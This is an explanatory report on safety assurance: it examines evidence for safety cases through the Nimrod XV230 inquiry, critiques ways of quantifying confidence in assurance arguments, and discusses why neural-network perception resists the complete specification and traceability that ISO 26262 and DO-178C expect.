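There is fairly wide agreement that somebody should write down why the evidence is enough, but much less that each developer should do so from scratch, or that a good argument can replace a demanding standard. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) ask whether the choice between goal-based and prescriptive standards rests on evidence or only on differing worldviews, and reach no definitive conclusion. Habli and colleagues, who are themselves at York, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor and warn that the field risks a crisis of legitimacy.

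## Do safety cases make systems safer?

To answer this directly, we would need accident rates from many similar systems, with and without safety cases. Habli and colleagues explain that this comparison is hard to make because few safety cases are public, companies can't easily share their data, and the research gets little funding. A controlled trial would also mean assuring the same expensive system twice, which senior managers are unlikely to approve. The before-and-after figures from Britain's offshore industry can't isolate the effect of safety cases either, because so much else changed at the same time.

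Researchers have studied whether safety cases work mostly through literature reviews, interviews and accounts of particular projects. The main study of effectiveness that Habli and colleagues discuss, by Rinehart and others in 2017, combined a literature review with interviews with people about their own practice. It produced seven claims in favour of assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. However, the literature behind those claims included very little systematic measurement. Habli and colleagues regard reports of success from large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

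For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Jinghui Cheng and three colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, including software developers, safety analysts, university researchers and two assessors from a US federal certifying agency. The participants later rated the importance of each benefit and difficulty from 1 to 5. Two benefits had the highest average rating, 3.86: safety cases help developers and assessors communicate, and they give a team a framework for thinking about safety. One analyst said that writing an argument down exposes assumptions that nobody has evidence for: "It forces you to be more rigorous in your thinking." The difficulty rated most important was navigating a large case. Some participants also worried that the method is too flexible, because a manufacturer that writes its own argument can leave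 out an awkward aspect of safety.

Cheng and colleagues recruited their nine participants through personal contacts and software safety conferences, where people who like safety cases are probably easier to find. The participants can suggest plausible ways a safety case helps, but their opinions can't show whether systems built with one had fewer accidents.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Accident inquiries let investigators compare the claims in a safety case with how the system failed. The best-known example is the inquiry into the loss of XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, after refuelling in the air, and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Software did not cause the fire, but a software safety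 case depends on the same kinds of argument and scrutiny.

The fuel most likely overflowed from a tank valve during refuelling, ran back along the fuselage and seeped into the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. A duct carrying very hot air through this bay ignited the fuel. The manufacturers had created the danger in three stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending it in about 1979 and adding permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

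BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary. A Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod completed the third phase, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

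The actual case contained errors that anyone familiar with the aircraft could have spotted. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, sets out the main ones.

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay. | The bay had neither detection nor suppression. |
| The hot duct is in use only while the engines start. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. |
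| Insulation keeps the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some parts of the ducting had none. |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006. |

The case also missed the danger from the overflow valve just in front of the bay, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from it and get back into the fuselage further aft.

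Several people could have caught these mistakes. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was among them. The review found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader, Baber, later said the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. All three organisations assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that they were only documenting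 what they already knew.

So a system can have an expensive, approved safety case and still be dangerous. The Nimrod case may even have made matters worse, because a reader who believed that the bay had fire suppression had less reason to think hard about a fire there. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, said that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by giving people a false sense of security. He still called the method "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep it. But he wanted short documents, written by the armed forces or their regulator instead of contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

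Lord Cullen had heard complaints about many of the same failings earlier, when he led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash years after Piper Alpha. One railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors tended to check paperwork instead of what was happening in practice. Such problems continued in the armed forces after the Nimrod review. The Military Aviation Authority, whose manual still uses the term "safety case", found that too many cases contained evidence but nothing to connect it to the overall claim.

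Supporters can blame each such failure on poor execution and credit each success to the method, so the claim that safety cases make systems safer is hard to refute. One accident is too little evidence to judge the method, but the same faults have recurred in railways and defence, which suggests that they are a normal risk of the approach. A regulator deciding whether to require safety cases has to consider how ordinary companies will write them under time and budget pressure.

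### Confirmation bias and defeaters

Like Rushby, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson worries about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek only evidence that fits one's beliefs. She argued in 2011 that safety cases are prone to it. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe starts with the conclusion and may stop looking once the argument seems good enough. Leveson suggested that safety cases could do harm even if they cost nothing. Habli and colleagues dismiss some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that developers only ever write them at the end of a project, but find the concern about confirmation bias credible.

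Haddon-Cave warned that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the goal at the top already asserts that the system is safe. He agreed with McDermid and Kelly that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not.

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed a more thorough answer, which they call Assurance 2.0. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they say that developers building a case should vigorously look for defeaters, or reasons the case might be wrong, and record each one with its resolution. When an engineer doubts a claim, the team turns the doubt into a specific objection, then refutes it with evidence or corrects the system or the argument. Some doubts will survive because the world is uncertain. For these, the team estimates how likely the problem is and how bad the consequences would be, then decides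 openly whether to accept the risk. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, one so well supported that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. The evaluators finish by writing down how they understand the system, what they think of the case and whether to deploy the system.

On the Nimrod, an obvious defeater would have been "this bay has no fire suppression system", and a look inside the bay would have confirmed it. But the reports already listed this hazard, H73, as open, and the ministry's team dismissed the doubt by rating the risk tolerable. A team using Assurance 2.0 could make the same mistake by accepting a serious doubt as a small remaining risk. Defeaters give a reviewer specific points to check, but someone still has to read the case and be willing to reject it. Kelly warned in 2008 that organisations often had people who could write a safety case but lacked people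 who could criticise one.

Some researchers who work with Assurance 2.0 also consider the problem unsolved. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) lists the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among the remaining limitations of Assurance 2.0.

### Templates, guidance and fallacies

Wassyng and others who prefer prescriptive standards object that safety cases leave too much to each developer. They also want stronger review and inspection, like those in civil engineering. Supporters of safety cases have responded with templates that list the topics an argument must cover.

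In a recent example, Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, divide the development of a vehicle into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and each of these into smaller stages. At every stage the developer considers six factors from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This makes the developer less likely to forget a topic, such as who trained the test drivers or how the company calibrated its sensors.

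Bloomfield and Rushby would instead move general knowledge out of individual cases. They discuss an example by Holloway in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's argument rests on four points: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for safe driving, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive less safely than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how anyone knows that these four points are the most important, or that they are enough. They would have specialists develop a theory of driving safety among young men, using statistics and known risk factors. The father's case would then cite the theory and show that it applies to Tim. This partly answers Wassyng's objection, since domain experts would develop and review the theory once and many developers could use it. A good theory would closely resemble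 a standard, except that it would have to include its reasons.

Templates also have drawbacks. Kelly warned that safety cases can become routine, with authors forcing the issues into a structure an assessor accepted last time. He thought organisations should worry when every case in a field starts to look the same. Habli and colleagues add that there are very few reports of anyone reusing argument patterns, particularly between organisations. Using a template also ensures only that an author has covered a topic. The Nimrod case would have passed on fire suppression because it included a statement on the subject.

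Reviewers also need guidance, partly because bad arguments can look convincing. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues published a catalogue of fallacies in safety arguments, drawn partly from real cases, to help people recognise them. Inferring that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years is an example of a weak argument that can look convincing. A long record is relevant evidence, but by 2005 the aircraft was older than it had been for most of that time, and the RAF was using it more heavily. The permanent refuelling equipment had been fitted for only about half of the 30 years. The inference needed an argument that these changes did not matter.

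Assurance 2.0 tries to expose such gaps by requiring the subclaims at each step to entail the claim they support. This helps catch bad reasoning, but not false premises. If the bay had contained a working suppression system, it would have been reasonable to conclude that the system reduced the danger. Finding out that it didn't contain one required inspecting the aircraft rather than analyzing the logic.

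### Why confidence resists a single number

An assessor has to decide whether a safety case justifies enough confidence to put a system into service, and a numerical measure of confidence would make that decision easier to explain. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines 12 ways to calculate one. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which link uncertain statements by probabilities. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelief from lack of knowledge. One uses weighted averages.

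Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, tried to reproduce the worked example published with each of the 12 techniques, then changed the inputs to see whether the output stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine. Of the other three, two had no example they could replicate, and the third had an example that was not a suitable basis for a counterexample.

One of the failures concerns an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. The argument works only if the list of hazards is complete. In the original example, 85% confidence that the list was complete produced 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway raised the first figure to 99.9%, confidence in safety rose to 90.0%. When they lowered it to 0.1%, which means an assessor is almost certain that the developers overlooked a hazard, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

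Another technique was sensitive to how engineers grouped the hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument with 21 hazards and very poor evidence about one of them. The resulting rating of support for the safety claim was 0.765 on a scale from 0 to 1, high enough for acceptance. When they described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the rating dropped to 0.079.

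Simpler rules have problems too. Suppose a claim depends on ten independent smaller claims, each with 95% confidence. Multiplying them gives

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

and adding up the doubts, which is safer if the claims may be related, gives

1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these calculations but abandoned them for general use. The result falls at each layer of a large case, so it is very low at the top almost regardless of the argument. Averaging avoids this fall, but it lets many strong claims hide a weak one.

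According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, the right calculation depends on why a step has several claims beneath it. If testing and code analysis both address the same fault, the second should increase confidence. If the claims cover separate hazards, good evidence about one does nothing to control another. Their new method therefore uses different formulas for different kinds of step, and applies them only after reviewers have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters. A condition on which the whole step depends, such as a complete list of hazards, multiplies the result:

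confidence in the claim = confidence from the claims beneath it × confidence in the condition

In the example with hazards A and B, the subclaims give 90% confidence. The formula lowers this to 76.5% if confidence in the list of hazards is 85%, and to 89.9% if it is 99.9%. If confidence in the list were 0.1%, the formula would give 0.09%, but the reviewers should already have rejected such an argument as unsound.

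These results are much more sensible, but the inputs are still judgements, and Graydon and Holloway point out that nobody has a trustworthy source for them. Such judgements can be unstable. In one experiment they discuss, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate steps in arguments on a five-point scale, and then to rate some of them again. A student's two ratings of the same conclusion typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. Experienced assessors might be more consistent, but the experiment did not include any.

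Even if a calculated figure of 80% is reliable, the assessor still has to know whether it is enough for this system, and few of the 12 proposals address that question. Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for any technique. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar answers. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should not produce very different figures. Over a long enough record, systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. Avoiding the known counterexamples, as the new method does, is a weaker requirement than any of these. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves treat the number as a supplement, useful for comparing two arguments or deciding where more evidence would be worth gathering.

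### Recent studies and better tests

Research published in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on how people gain confidence in a case. Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed practitioners for a 2025 paper. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, the participants doubted both that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" and that the quantitative methods gave trustworthy results. Diemert's 2026 thesis, *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, proposes a new method for cases whose evidence changes while the system is in use. It uses a series of analyses and a case study to evaluate properties such as the method's stability, sensitivity and ability to handle large cases. These are sensible requirements for a measure of confidence, but a method could meet all of them without predicting which systems will fail.

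Habli and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "An Impending Crisis?", think the field needs a different kind of research, one that compares safety cases with other ways of spending the same money, such as following a stricter standard. They assume that safety cases have some effect, since producing them at least uses money that could go to other safety work. Practitioners often like safety cases, but this may show only that writing them persuades engineers that they are valuable.

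Because full trials are expensive, Habli and colleagues propose that researchers first develop explanations of how a safety case might change what engineers do, including some unfavourable to safety cases, and then look for observations that favour one explanation over another. The researchers would need to watch people at work, because industrial practice rarely matches the simplified problems in research papers and the same technique may work in one company and fail in another.

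Whether automation would improve safety cases depends on how they help. Researchers often treat the manual work in safety cases as a weakness, and Chen and colleagues designed their templates to feed software that draws the diagrams automatically. If safety cases help mainly by giving assessors a clear and complete account, such tools should make them better and cheaper. But Habli and colleagues raise the possibility that safety cases work by making engineers understand their own system, as the analyst in Cheng's study described. If so, a tool that wrote the argument for the engineers could remove most of the benefit.

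## Can the behaviour of a neural network be specified and traced to its requirements?

The engineers of an insulin pump can state in advance how it should respond to every keystroke, and point to the code that produces each response. Nobody can write down the correct output for every input to a network that recognises pedestrians, or say which part of the network meets which requirement. Engineers can still specify some of the network's behaviour, so the practical question is how much, and whether that includes the behaviour that matters most for safety.

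### The V model

ISO 26262 and the usual practice in aviation arrange development in the shape of a V. Engineers start at the top left with hazards and work down, making the requirements more detailed until they reach code at the bottom. Then they work up the right side, testing single units of code, then combinations of units, and finally the whole system. Each level on the left is the specification for the level below it and sets the criteria for the tests at the same height on the right.

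At each step down, engineers check the new level against the one above. The new level may add detail, but it may not contradict the level above or introduce extra behaviour. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) explains why this check needs a complete specification. The paper treats a specification as a function f: I → O from the system's possible inputs I to its outputs O, which is complete if it gives an output for every input. If an input has no specified output, a reviewer has nothing to compare the code with, and a tester cannot say whether a result is right.

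One of their examples is an airbag, which must open in an accident and stay shut otherwise. No sensor directly measures whether an accident is happening, so engineers instead use a threshold for acceleration in a certain direction. This makes the specification complete, because the threshold determines what the airbag should do for every possible reading.

A complete specification can still be wrong. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration as a crash, and the airbag opened and caused an accident. As on the A320 at Warsaw, the software had done what its specification required. But the airbag's rule was explicit, so engineers could in principle have checked beforehand which harmless events would also exceed the threshold.

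### From "avoid pedestrians" to a training set

The table follows the airbag and a pedestrian detector down the left side of the V, with simplified requirements.

| Level | Airbag | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The airbag opens during normal driving | The car drives towards a pedestrian without braking |
| Safety goal | Keep the airbag shut unless there is an accident | Avoid hitting pedestrians |
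| System requirement | Recognise an accident by its acceleration | Brake for any pedestrian in the car's path |
| Software requirement | Open the airbag only above a set threshold | Report every pedestrian within 10 metres |
| Detailed rule | Compare each reading with the threshold | None: developers supply labelled images |

The upper rows are no harder for the detector than for the airbag. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, accept that engineers can state a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard. The difficulty starts with specifying which camera images contain a pedestrian. Nobody could list them all, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The specification would therefore have to be a rule.

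Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, consider one such rule: a pedestrian is a standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected. Almost anything that fits this description is a pedestrian, but the rule leaves out people who are in a wheelchair, have one arm, or have their head hidden behind a signpost. Adding exceptions would not be enough, because the rule is written in terms of legs and heads, while the camera supplies only pixels. Someone would have to define a leg in terms of pixels, which is the original problem again. They call this the grounding problem.

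Developers therefore train a network on labelled images instead. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes such data as an implicit specification, which is necessarily incomplete. The airbag's threshold covers every possible reading, but a million labelled photographs give the right answers only for themselves. Spanfelner and colleagues make the same point about thousands of hours of recorded driving. The training algorithm extends the answers to all other images, and no document states what those answers should be.

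A network can match its samples well and still have learned the wrong relation. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a straight line to points from a sine curve. Between x = 0 and x = 0.5, the line y = x stays within about 0.02 of sin x, so it would pass most tests on points from that range. At x = 3, the line gives 3, while the sine is 0.14. Training can find the best line but cannot show that a line was the wrong choice. Deep networks are far more flexible than a line, but their developers also have to justify how the networks behave away from the samples.

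Salay and colleagues do not accept training as a form of verification. The algorithm adjusts the network until it agrees with the training set, as far as the network's design allows, so this agreement is not independent evidence that the network is right. Developers keep separate images for testing, but these are only more samples and may not represent what the car will meet. The lack of a specification also undermines much of the rest of ISO 26262. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that about half of the standard's methods for verifying and testing software depend on a specification.

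### Are some tasks unspecifiable in principle?

Spanfelner and colleagues do not expect better sensors or faster computers to solve the problem. Stability control and anti-lock brakes depend on the physics of the car itself, which engineers can describe well enough to derive complete requirements. A driver assistance system, however, must also interpret its surroundings and predict what other people will do.

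An emergency brake might be required to act only when a collision is unavoidable. Physical limits alone can establish this only a few hundred milliseconds before impact, too late for braking to help much. To act sooner, the system needs assumptions about drivers' reactions, tyres and the movements of other vehicles, and some of these will sometimes be false. The system may also misidentify objects. A radar that cannot measure height may mistake a drinks can or a manhole cover for a car, and tuning the system to ignore more cans will tend to make it miss more cars.

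Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that the V model has a gap between safety goals and software requirements. The safety goals concern braking for vehicles, but the software requirements describe a general-purpose program that could learn almost anything. The program becomes a vehicle detector only when developers tune it on sample data, after writing much of the code, and they have no detailed requirement to check the result against. They can test that every artificial neuron multiplies and adds correctly without learning whether the car will brake for the right things.

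Salay and colleagues add an argument from psychology. A car that drives among people has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian". The researchers cite studies suggesting that rules capture such categories only partly, and that people also need examples. Such perception may therefore be "inherently unspecifiable", and learning from examples may be the only way to build it. They recommend that ISO 26262 require conventional programming wherever engineers can specify a function fully, and relax the demand for a complete specification elsewhere.

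Research on how people sort objects into categories does not prove that a good enough rule for a braking system is impossible, so "in principle" is too strong. Engineers can also sometimes avoid having to define the category. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians, and they think that engineers could specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely, using radar and laser sensors. This does not work when the car has to know which obstacle is a person, for example when it cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles. A car also needs to recognise pedestrians because they may change direction at any moment. "Obstacle" probably has hard cases too, such as the drinks can.

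Whether engineers can specify a system's behaviour depends on its task, not on whether it uses a neural network. A hand-written pedestrian detector would also lack a definition of "pedestrian", and some networks do tasks that engineers can specify. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a network from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power, so engineers can in principle check its answer for any flight by running that algorithm. Recognising a runway from a camera is hard to specify, like recognising a pedestrian. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues at Airbus and the University of Toulouse conclude in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) that nobody can describe every way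 a runway may look in all weather and light.

### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019) use the term "semantic gap" for cases that lack the conditions normally needed to specify the intended behaviour completely. The gap is between what designers and the public want from a system and what the requirements state. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A person who sets out with only that goal fills in the details on the way, such as how much room to give a wobbling cyclist. Developers of a self-driving car hand these decisions to a machine that does not understand the context as a person would.

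Conventional software can also have a semantic gap, as the definition of "on the ground" did at Warsaw, but the gap is harder to find in a neural network because part of the specification consists of data. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, argue that specifications must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. For example, if the people who label images disagree about whether someone on a scooter is a pedestrian, the training set will contain inconsistent answers that no engineer chose. A reviewer who could question a written requirement is unlikely to notice this inconsistency across a million photographs.

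In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) consider what it would take to assure autonomous AI systems to a level comparable with conventional safety-critical systems. They look for the causes of uncertainty in the assurance arguments and propose extensions to the usual methods. They claim only that these extensions together "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

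*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study of 19 people at five companies, suggests that the problem affects engineers' daily work. Participants had difficulty specifying requirements at the start of a project and often worked from example scenarios and descriptions of the operating domain instead. They also reported trouble breaking requirements down, tracing them, and writing specifications for data and labels.

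Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly connected with the Swedish car industry. They conclude that requirements documents gradually stop matching what the system does as developers retrain networks and change sensors. New abilities also create unwritten requirements. When a system starts to predict where a pedestrian will go, for example, someone needs to decide how accurate and how fast the prediction must be. Both studies rely on what people reported, and neither measured how often documents were out of date or whether anyone was hurt as a result.

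### Why traceability stops at the network

DO-178C requires links between requirements and code, which let a reviewer confirm that the developers implemented each requirement and find out why each line of code is there. Vidot and colleagues explain that a trained network breaks these links because it is one large arithmetic formula, and engineers cannot connect its weights to particular requirements.

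In a conventional program, an engineer can remove the line that makes the car stop at a red light and predict what will change. Training a neural network adjusts all the weights together, so a single weight may help to detect children, cyclists and people with umbrellas. Removing that weight may change many outputs slightly, and no requirement covers those changes.

An engineer might still find a group of units that responds mainly to wheelchairs, but could not count on finding it in the next version of the network. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce different networks even from the same data, and that a slightly different training set can change the internal structure arbitrarily. Developers might therefore have to redraw any map from requirements to groups of weights each time they retrain.

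Losing the upward links is particularly harmful because they help to expose unintended behaviour. In conventional software, the developer has to justify or remove any code that serves no requirement. This check is useless for a network because no individual weight has its own requirement. Vidot and colleagues warn that mislabelled data or a poor training process can introduce unintended behaviour that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent.

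Bezzecchi and colleagues describe European guidance that calls for developers to record how they produced each version of a network, from collecting raw data to the final training run. If a detector starts to miss cyclists, engineers can check these records for changes to the data or settings. The records show where the weights came from, but engineers can't use them to trace each weight to a requirement.

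Traceability can also fail between the requirements for the car and those for the detector. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* gives the example of a car that must identify every stop sign in time to stop comfortably. Its developers have to turn this into requirements for the data and for the network's accuracy and robustness. They might require the network to find 99% of signs in single images, but they would need to justify choosing 99% rather than 99.9%. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that some safety cases for automated driving concerned the whole vehicle and others a single network, with no argument to connect them. They offer a template for the missing argument that treats the network as a whole, so it does not depend on tracing the weights.

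### End-to-end driving

All of this assumes that the car has a pedestrian detector. In a conventional design, one part of the software finds objects, another predicts their movements, and another plans a path. An end-to-end system uses a single trained network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Salay and colleagues discuss an early example from 2016, in which a network learned to steer from raw sensor data, without separate parts for finding lanes or planning a path.

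Standards rely on software being divided into separate parts. ISO 26262 describes software as a hierarchy of components, limits their size, and requires each to have a clear purpose, so that an assessor can understand a complex system one piece at a time. An end-to-end network has no component to which a requirement to report pedestrians could apply, because its layers do not correspond to tasks such as "find the lane". Salay and colleagues add that an end-to-end system sometimes needs exponentially more training data than a design with programmed parts. In 2017 they recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components.

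Some developers have since chosen end-to-end designs anyway. Saeeda and Abraham report from their interviews a move towards such designs, and warn that requirements written for older designs can contradict the new ones. Chen and colleagues apply their safety case templates to an end-to-end vehicle. The templates divide up the development work, not the software, so they do not need the network to have separate parts. An assessor can follow such an argument to what the developers did, but not to the part of the software that stops the car for a child.

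End-to-end designs avoid the need for a rule that defines which images contain a person. Developers can instead require that the vehicle not hit anyone, which is easier to state and can be checked on the vehicle as a whole. Spanfelner and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this option, in which engineers treat the complete system as a black box, run it on a large set of real data, and calculate a failure rate. With enough data, they might not need to verify the software inside at all. The safety case would then depend almost entirely on testing.

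### Partial specifications, data requirements and domain models

Engineers who cannot specify everything can still specify something. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, meaning a constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy. If F is the detector and I an image of an object, one constraint is

F(I) = yes ⇒ the object in I is less than 8 feet tall

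This covers an unlimited number of images, which no training set can do. Developers can use it to find mistakes in the labels, to guide training, and to check the network's answers while the car is driving. Another kind of constraint states which changes should make no difference:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

Here g might move the person slightly to the right or add snow to the scene. Developers can also use g to make new training images from old ones.

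The height limit is easy to check and can reject a lamp post that the network has taken for a person, but it cannot reveal a person whom the network has missed, which is the most dangerous error. The limit is also a matter of judgement. Salay and colleagues suggested 9 feet in 2017, and a performer on stilts might be taller than that. Salay and Czarnecki describe a more cautious use, in which the car treats any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian whenever the network is unsure. This gives some protection against missed pedestrians, but only if the network's confidence is reliable. The rule would not apply if the network confidently classified a crouching child as a bin.

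A second approach is to write requirements for the data. Salay and Czarnecki want the dataset to cover the range of possible inputs, with more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous. Developers can divide the inputs by factors such as light, weather, posture and distance, and check that they have images for the important combinations. Ten factors with five values each give nearly ten million combinations. The list of factors may also be incomplete, and an assessor cannot find a missing factor by counting images. Vidot and colleagues accept that this approach moves the difficulty to describing the operating domain thoroughly enough and showing that the data represent it.

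*A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) describes defining traceable requirements as one of the most significant challenges in assuring machine learning, and works through an example for a car's perception component. Such work can restore the links from a hazard to the network as a whole and to its data, but the links inside the network are still missing.

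Researchers are also trying to describe the operating domain more precisely. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes formal models that people can read and computers can check. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations for how some affect others. For example, a low sun and a wet road might increase glare, and glare might reduce the distance at which a camera can detect a person. Developers could use such a model to state the conditions in which a car may drive itself, even if they cannot define a pedestrian. However, the model can include only causes that somebody has thought of, and the car still has to detect when conditions no longer match it. The engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* said that detecting when a vehicle has left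 its operating domain was one of their difficulties.

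## Which reviews and tests written for program code still work on a neural network?

Engineers who can specify only part of a network's behaviour still have to check that part. ISO 26262 lists dozens of ways to check car software, from reading code with colleagues to measuring how much of the code the tests have run. Some work on a neural network unchanged, but many of the reviews only work if a person can read the program.

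### The techniques in ISO 26262

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists techniques in tables. Each row is a technique, and the columns are the standard's four integrity levels, from A, the least strict, to D. Two plus signs mean the technique is highly recommended at that level, one means it is recommended, and a circle means there is no recommendation for or against it. For example, at levels C and D the standard highly recommends handling errors by "graceful degradation", in which a failing system drops its less important functions first. It highly recommends running independent channels in parallel only at level D.

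In 2017 Salay and colleagues assessed whether these techniques apply to machine learning. Of the 75 techniques they counted, 34 concern single units of software and the rest concern the architecture that connects the units. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside single units, so they concentrated on the 34. About 40% of these did not apply to a trained model at all. The others applied directly or needed some adaptation.

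| Technique | Does it apply to a network? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary value analysis: test at the edges of the permitted inputs | Yes | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
| Fault injection: damage the software on purpose and watch the effect | Yes | Engineers can break links between units or change weights at random |
| Walk-through: the author leads colleagues through the code | After adaptation | People cannot follow weights as they follow code |
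| No multiple use of variable names | No | A trained model has no variable names |

The 40% does not measure lost safety. For example, the rule about variable names exists to stop programmers from confusing two quantities, and a network has no variable names. Salay and colleagues therefore suggested that the standard specify the purpose of each technique, such as making software clearer to its readers, and accept any mature method that serves that purpose. They also pointed out that the tables favour languages such as C and fit even some established styles of conventional programming badly. More worryingly, the highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged were mostly those for the lower integrity levels.

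A year later, Salay and Czarnecki listed 83 methods in Part 6 and identified which methods each obstacle ruled out. They gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaged the results over the four levels. They again found that a missing specification eliminates about half of the methods for both verification and testing. If a specification exists but nobody can interpret the network, 97% of the testing methods, by weight, remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do. Testing methods need only inputs and outputs, while reviewers and analysts need to understand what is inside the network. A pedestrian detector faces both obstacles. The standard's 2018 edition does not help, since it never explicitly mentions deep neural networks, as Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) note in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*.

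Conventional checks remain useful for the conventional code around a network. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) applied static analysis, which searches code for errors without running it, to YOLO, a common open-source program that recognises objects in images. They found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and many places where the program did not check that data were valid. Without those checks, the program could load wrong but plausible weights, and a car would then run a different network from the one its engineers had tested.

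### Structural coverage

Testers of critical software also measure structural coverage. The simplest measure, statement coverage, is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. The most demanding measure in common use is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires for Level A software. A decision is a point where the program chooses between two paths, and a condition is one of the true-or-false facts the choice depends on. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

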